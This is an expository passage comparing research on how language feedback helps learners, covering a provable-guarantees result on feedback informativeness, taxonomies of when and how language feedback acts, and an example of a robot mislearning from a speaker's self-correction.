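*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves how much informative feedback can reduce the difficulty of a learning problem. Difficulty here is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. In one example, the learner must find a hidden solution with *L* steps and *n* options for each step. The second column of the table gives the order of growth of this problem's difficulty. The third gives the maximum number of times a learner that rules out options systematically can fail when there are ten steps with four options each.

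| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Growth of difficulty | Most failures, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | $n^L$ | 1,048,575 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $nL$ | 30 |
| The first wrong step and its replacement | $L$ | 10 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

Locating the mistake removes most of the guesswork, because the learner can then solve the steps one after another. Supplying a replacement for the mistaken step removes the guesswork that remains within each step.

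The proof assumes that the learner considers a set of possible descriptions of the problem that includes the true one, and that it can tell which rewards each description implies and whether a remark contradicts that description. It also assumes that the true description fits the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other. Systematically misleading criticism violates this last assumption.

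Xu and colleagues also built a version of their algorithm around a language model. In Battleship and Minesweeper, it collected more reward than the same model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Both agents received feedback in words, so the comparison doesn't measure the advantage of words over rewards. The model's weights didn't change, so it is unclear how much it would retain in a new game. The hidden-solution example has the same limitation, because a learner that finds one solution may not have learned to solve other problems.

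### Classification by when language takes effect

In their 2026 survey, Tayal and colleagues classify language by when it takes effect and what it changes. Corrections appear in all three of their categories.

| When language takes effect | What it changes | How long the effect lasts | Corrections in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone defines the task | Goals, observations, actions or rewards | As long as the task definition | Short remarks that amend one step of a robot's plan |
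| While the model works on an answer | The answer or the reasoning behind it | One attempt, unless a memory stores it | A model's criticism of its own answer |
| During training | The model's weights | All later attempts | Training on summaries revised after feedback |

The survey's example of a coding agent shows why timing matters. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests and uses the error messages to revise its work. Developers can later train the model on the successful and failed attempts. The same error message thus first helps improve one program and may later affect every program the model writes. A model can also learn to use a critique in its prompt without giving better first answers, a problem that this classification highlights and Scheurer and colleagues' contrast leaves out.

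Tayal and colleagues classify methods by when they use language, which doesn't show what the language is about. The training category includes detailed critiques, written principles and simple preferences between two answers, but only the critiques identify a fault in a particular output. Spoken corrections to robots are in the same category as task descriptions, although they respond to something the robot has just done. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that some methods fit more than one category.

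*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. It places verbal corrections under feedback that instructs, compares behaviours and refers to something the person has observed. This classification recognises that corrections depend on the agent's output, but it separates them from feedback that evaluates. "You let go too early. Hold the mug until it is over the sink" both evaluates and instructs. Cheng and colleagues would divide it into an explanation of a past mistake and a suggestion for the future.

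None of these classifications distinguish the speaker's mistakes from the robot's. Röder and Eppe include the case of a person who says "reach the red cube" but means the green one, and then adds "No, sorry, I mean the green cube". The robot had correctly followed the words it heard. Treating the remark as a further instruction works well here, because the robot then goes to the green cube. But if a training method treats the remark as a correction, removes it and keeps the original request, the robot learns that "red" means green.
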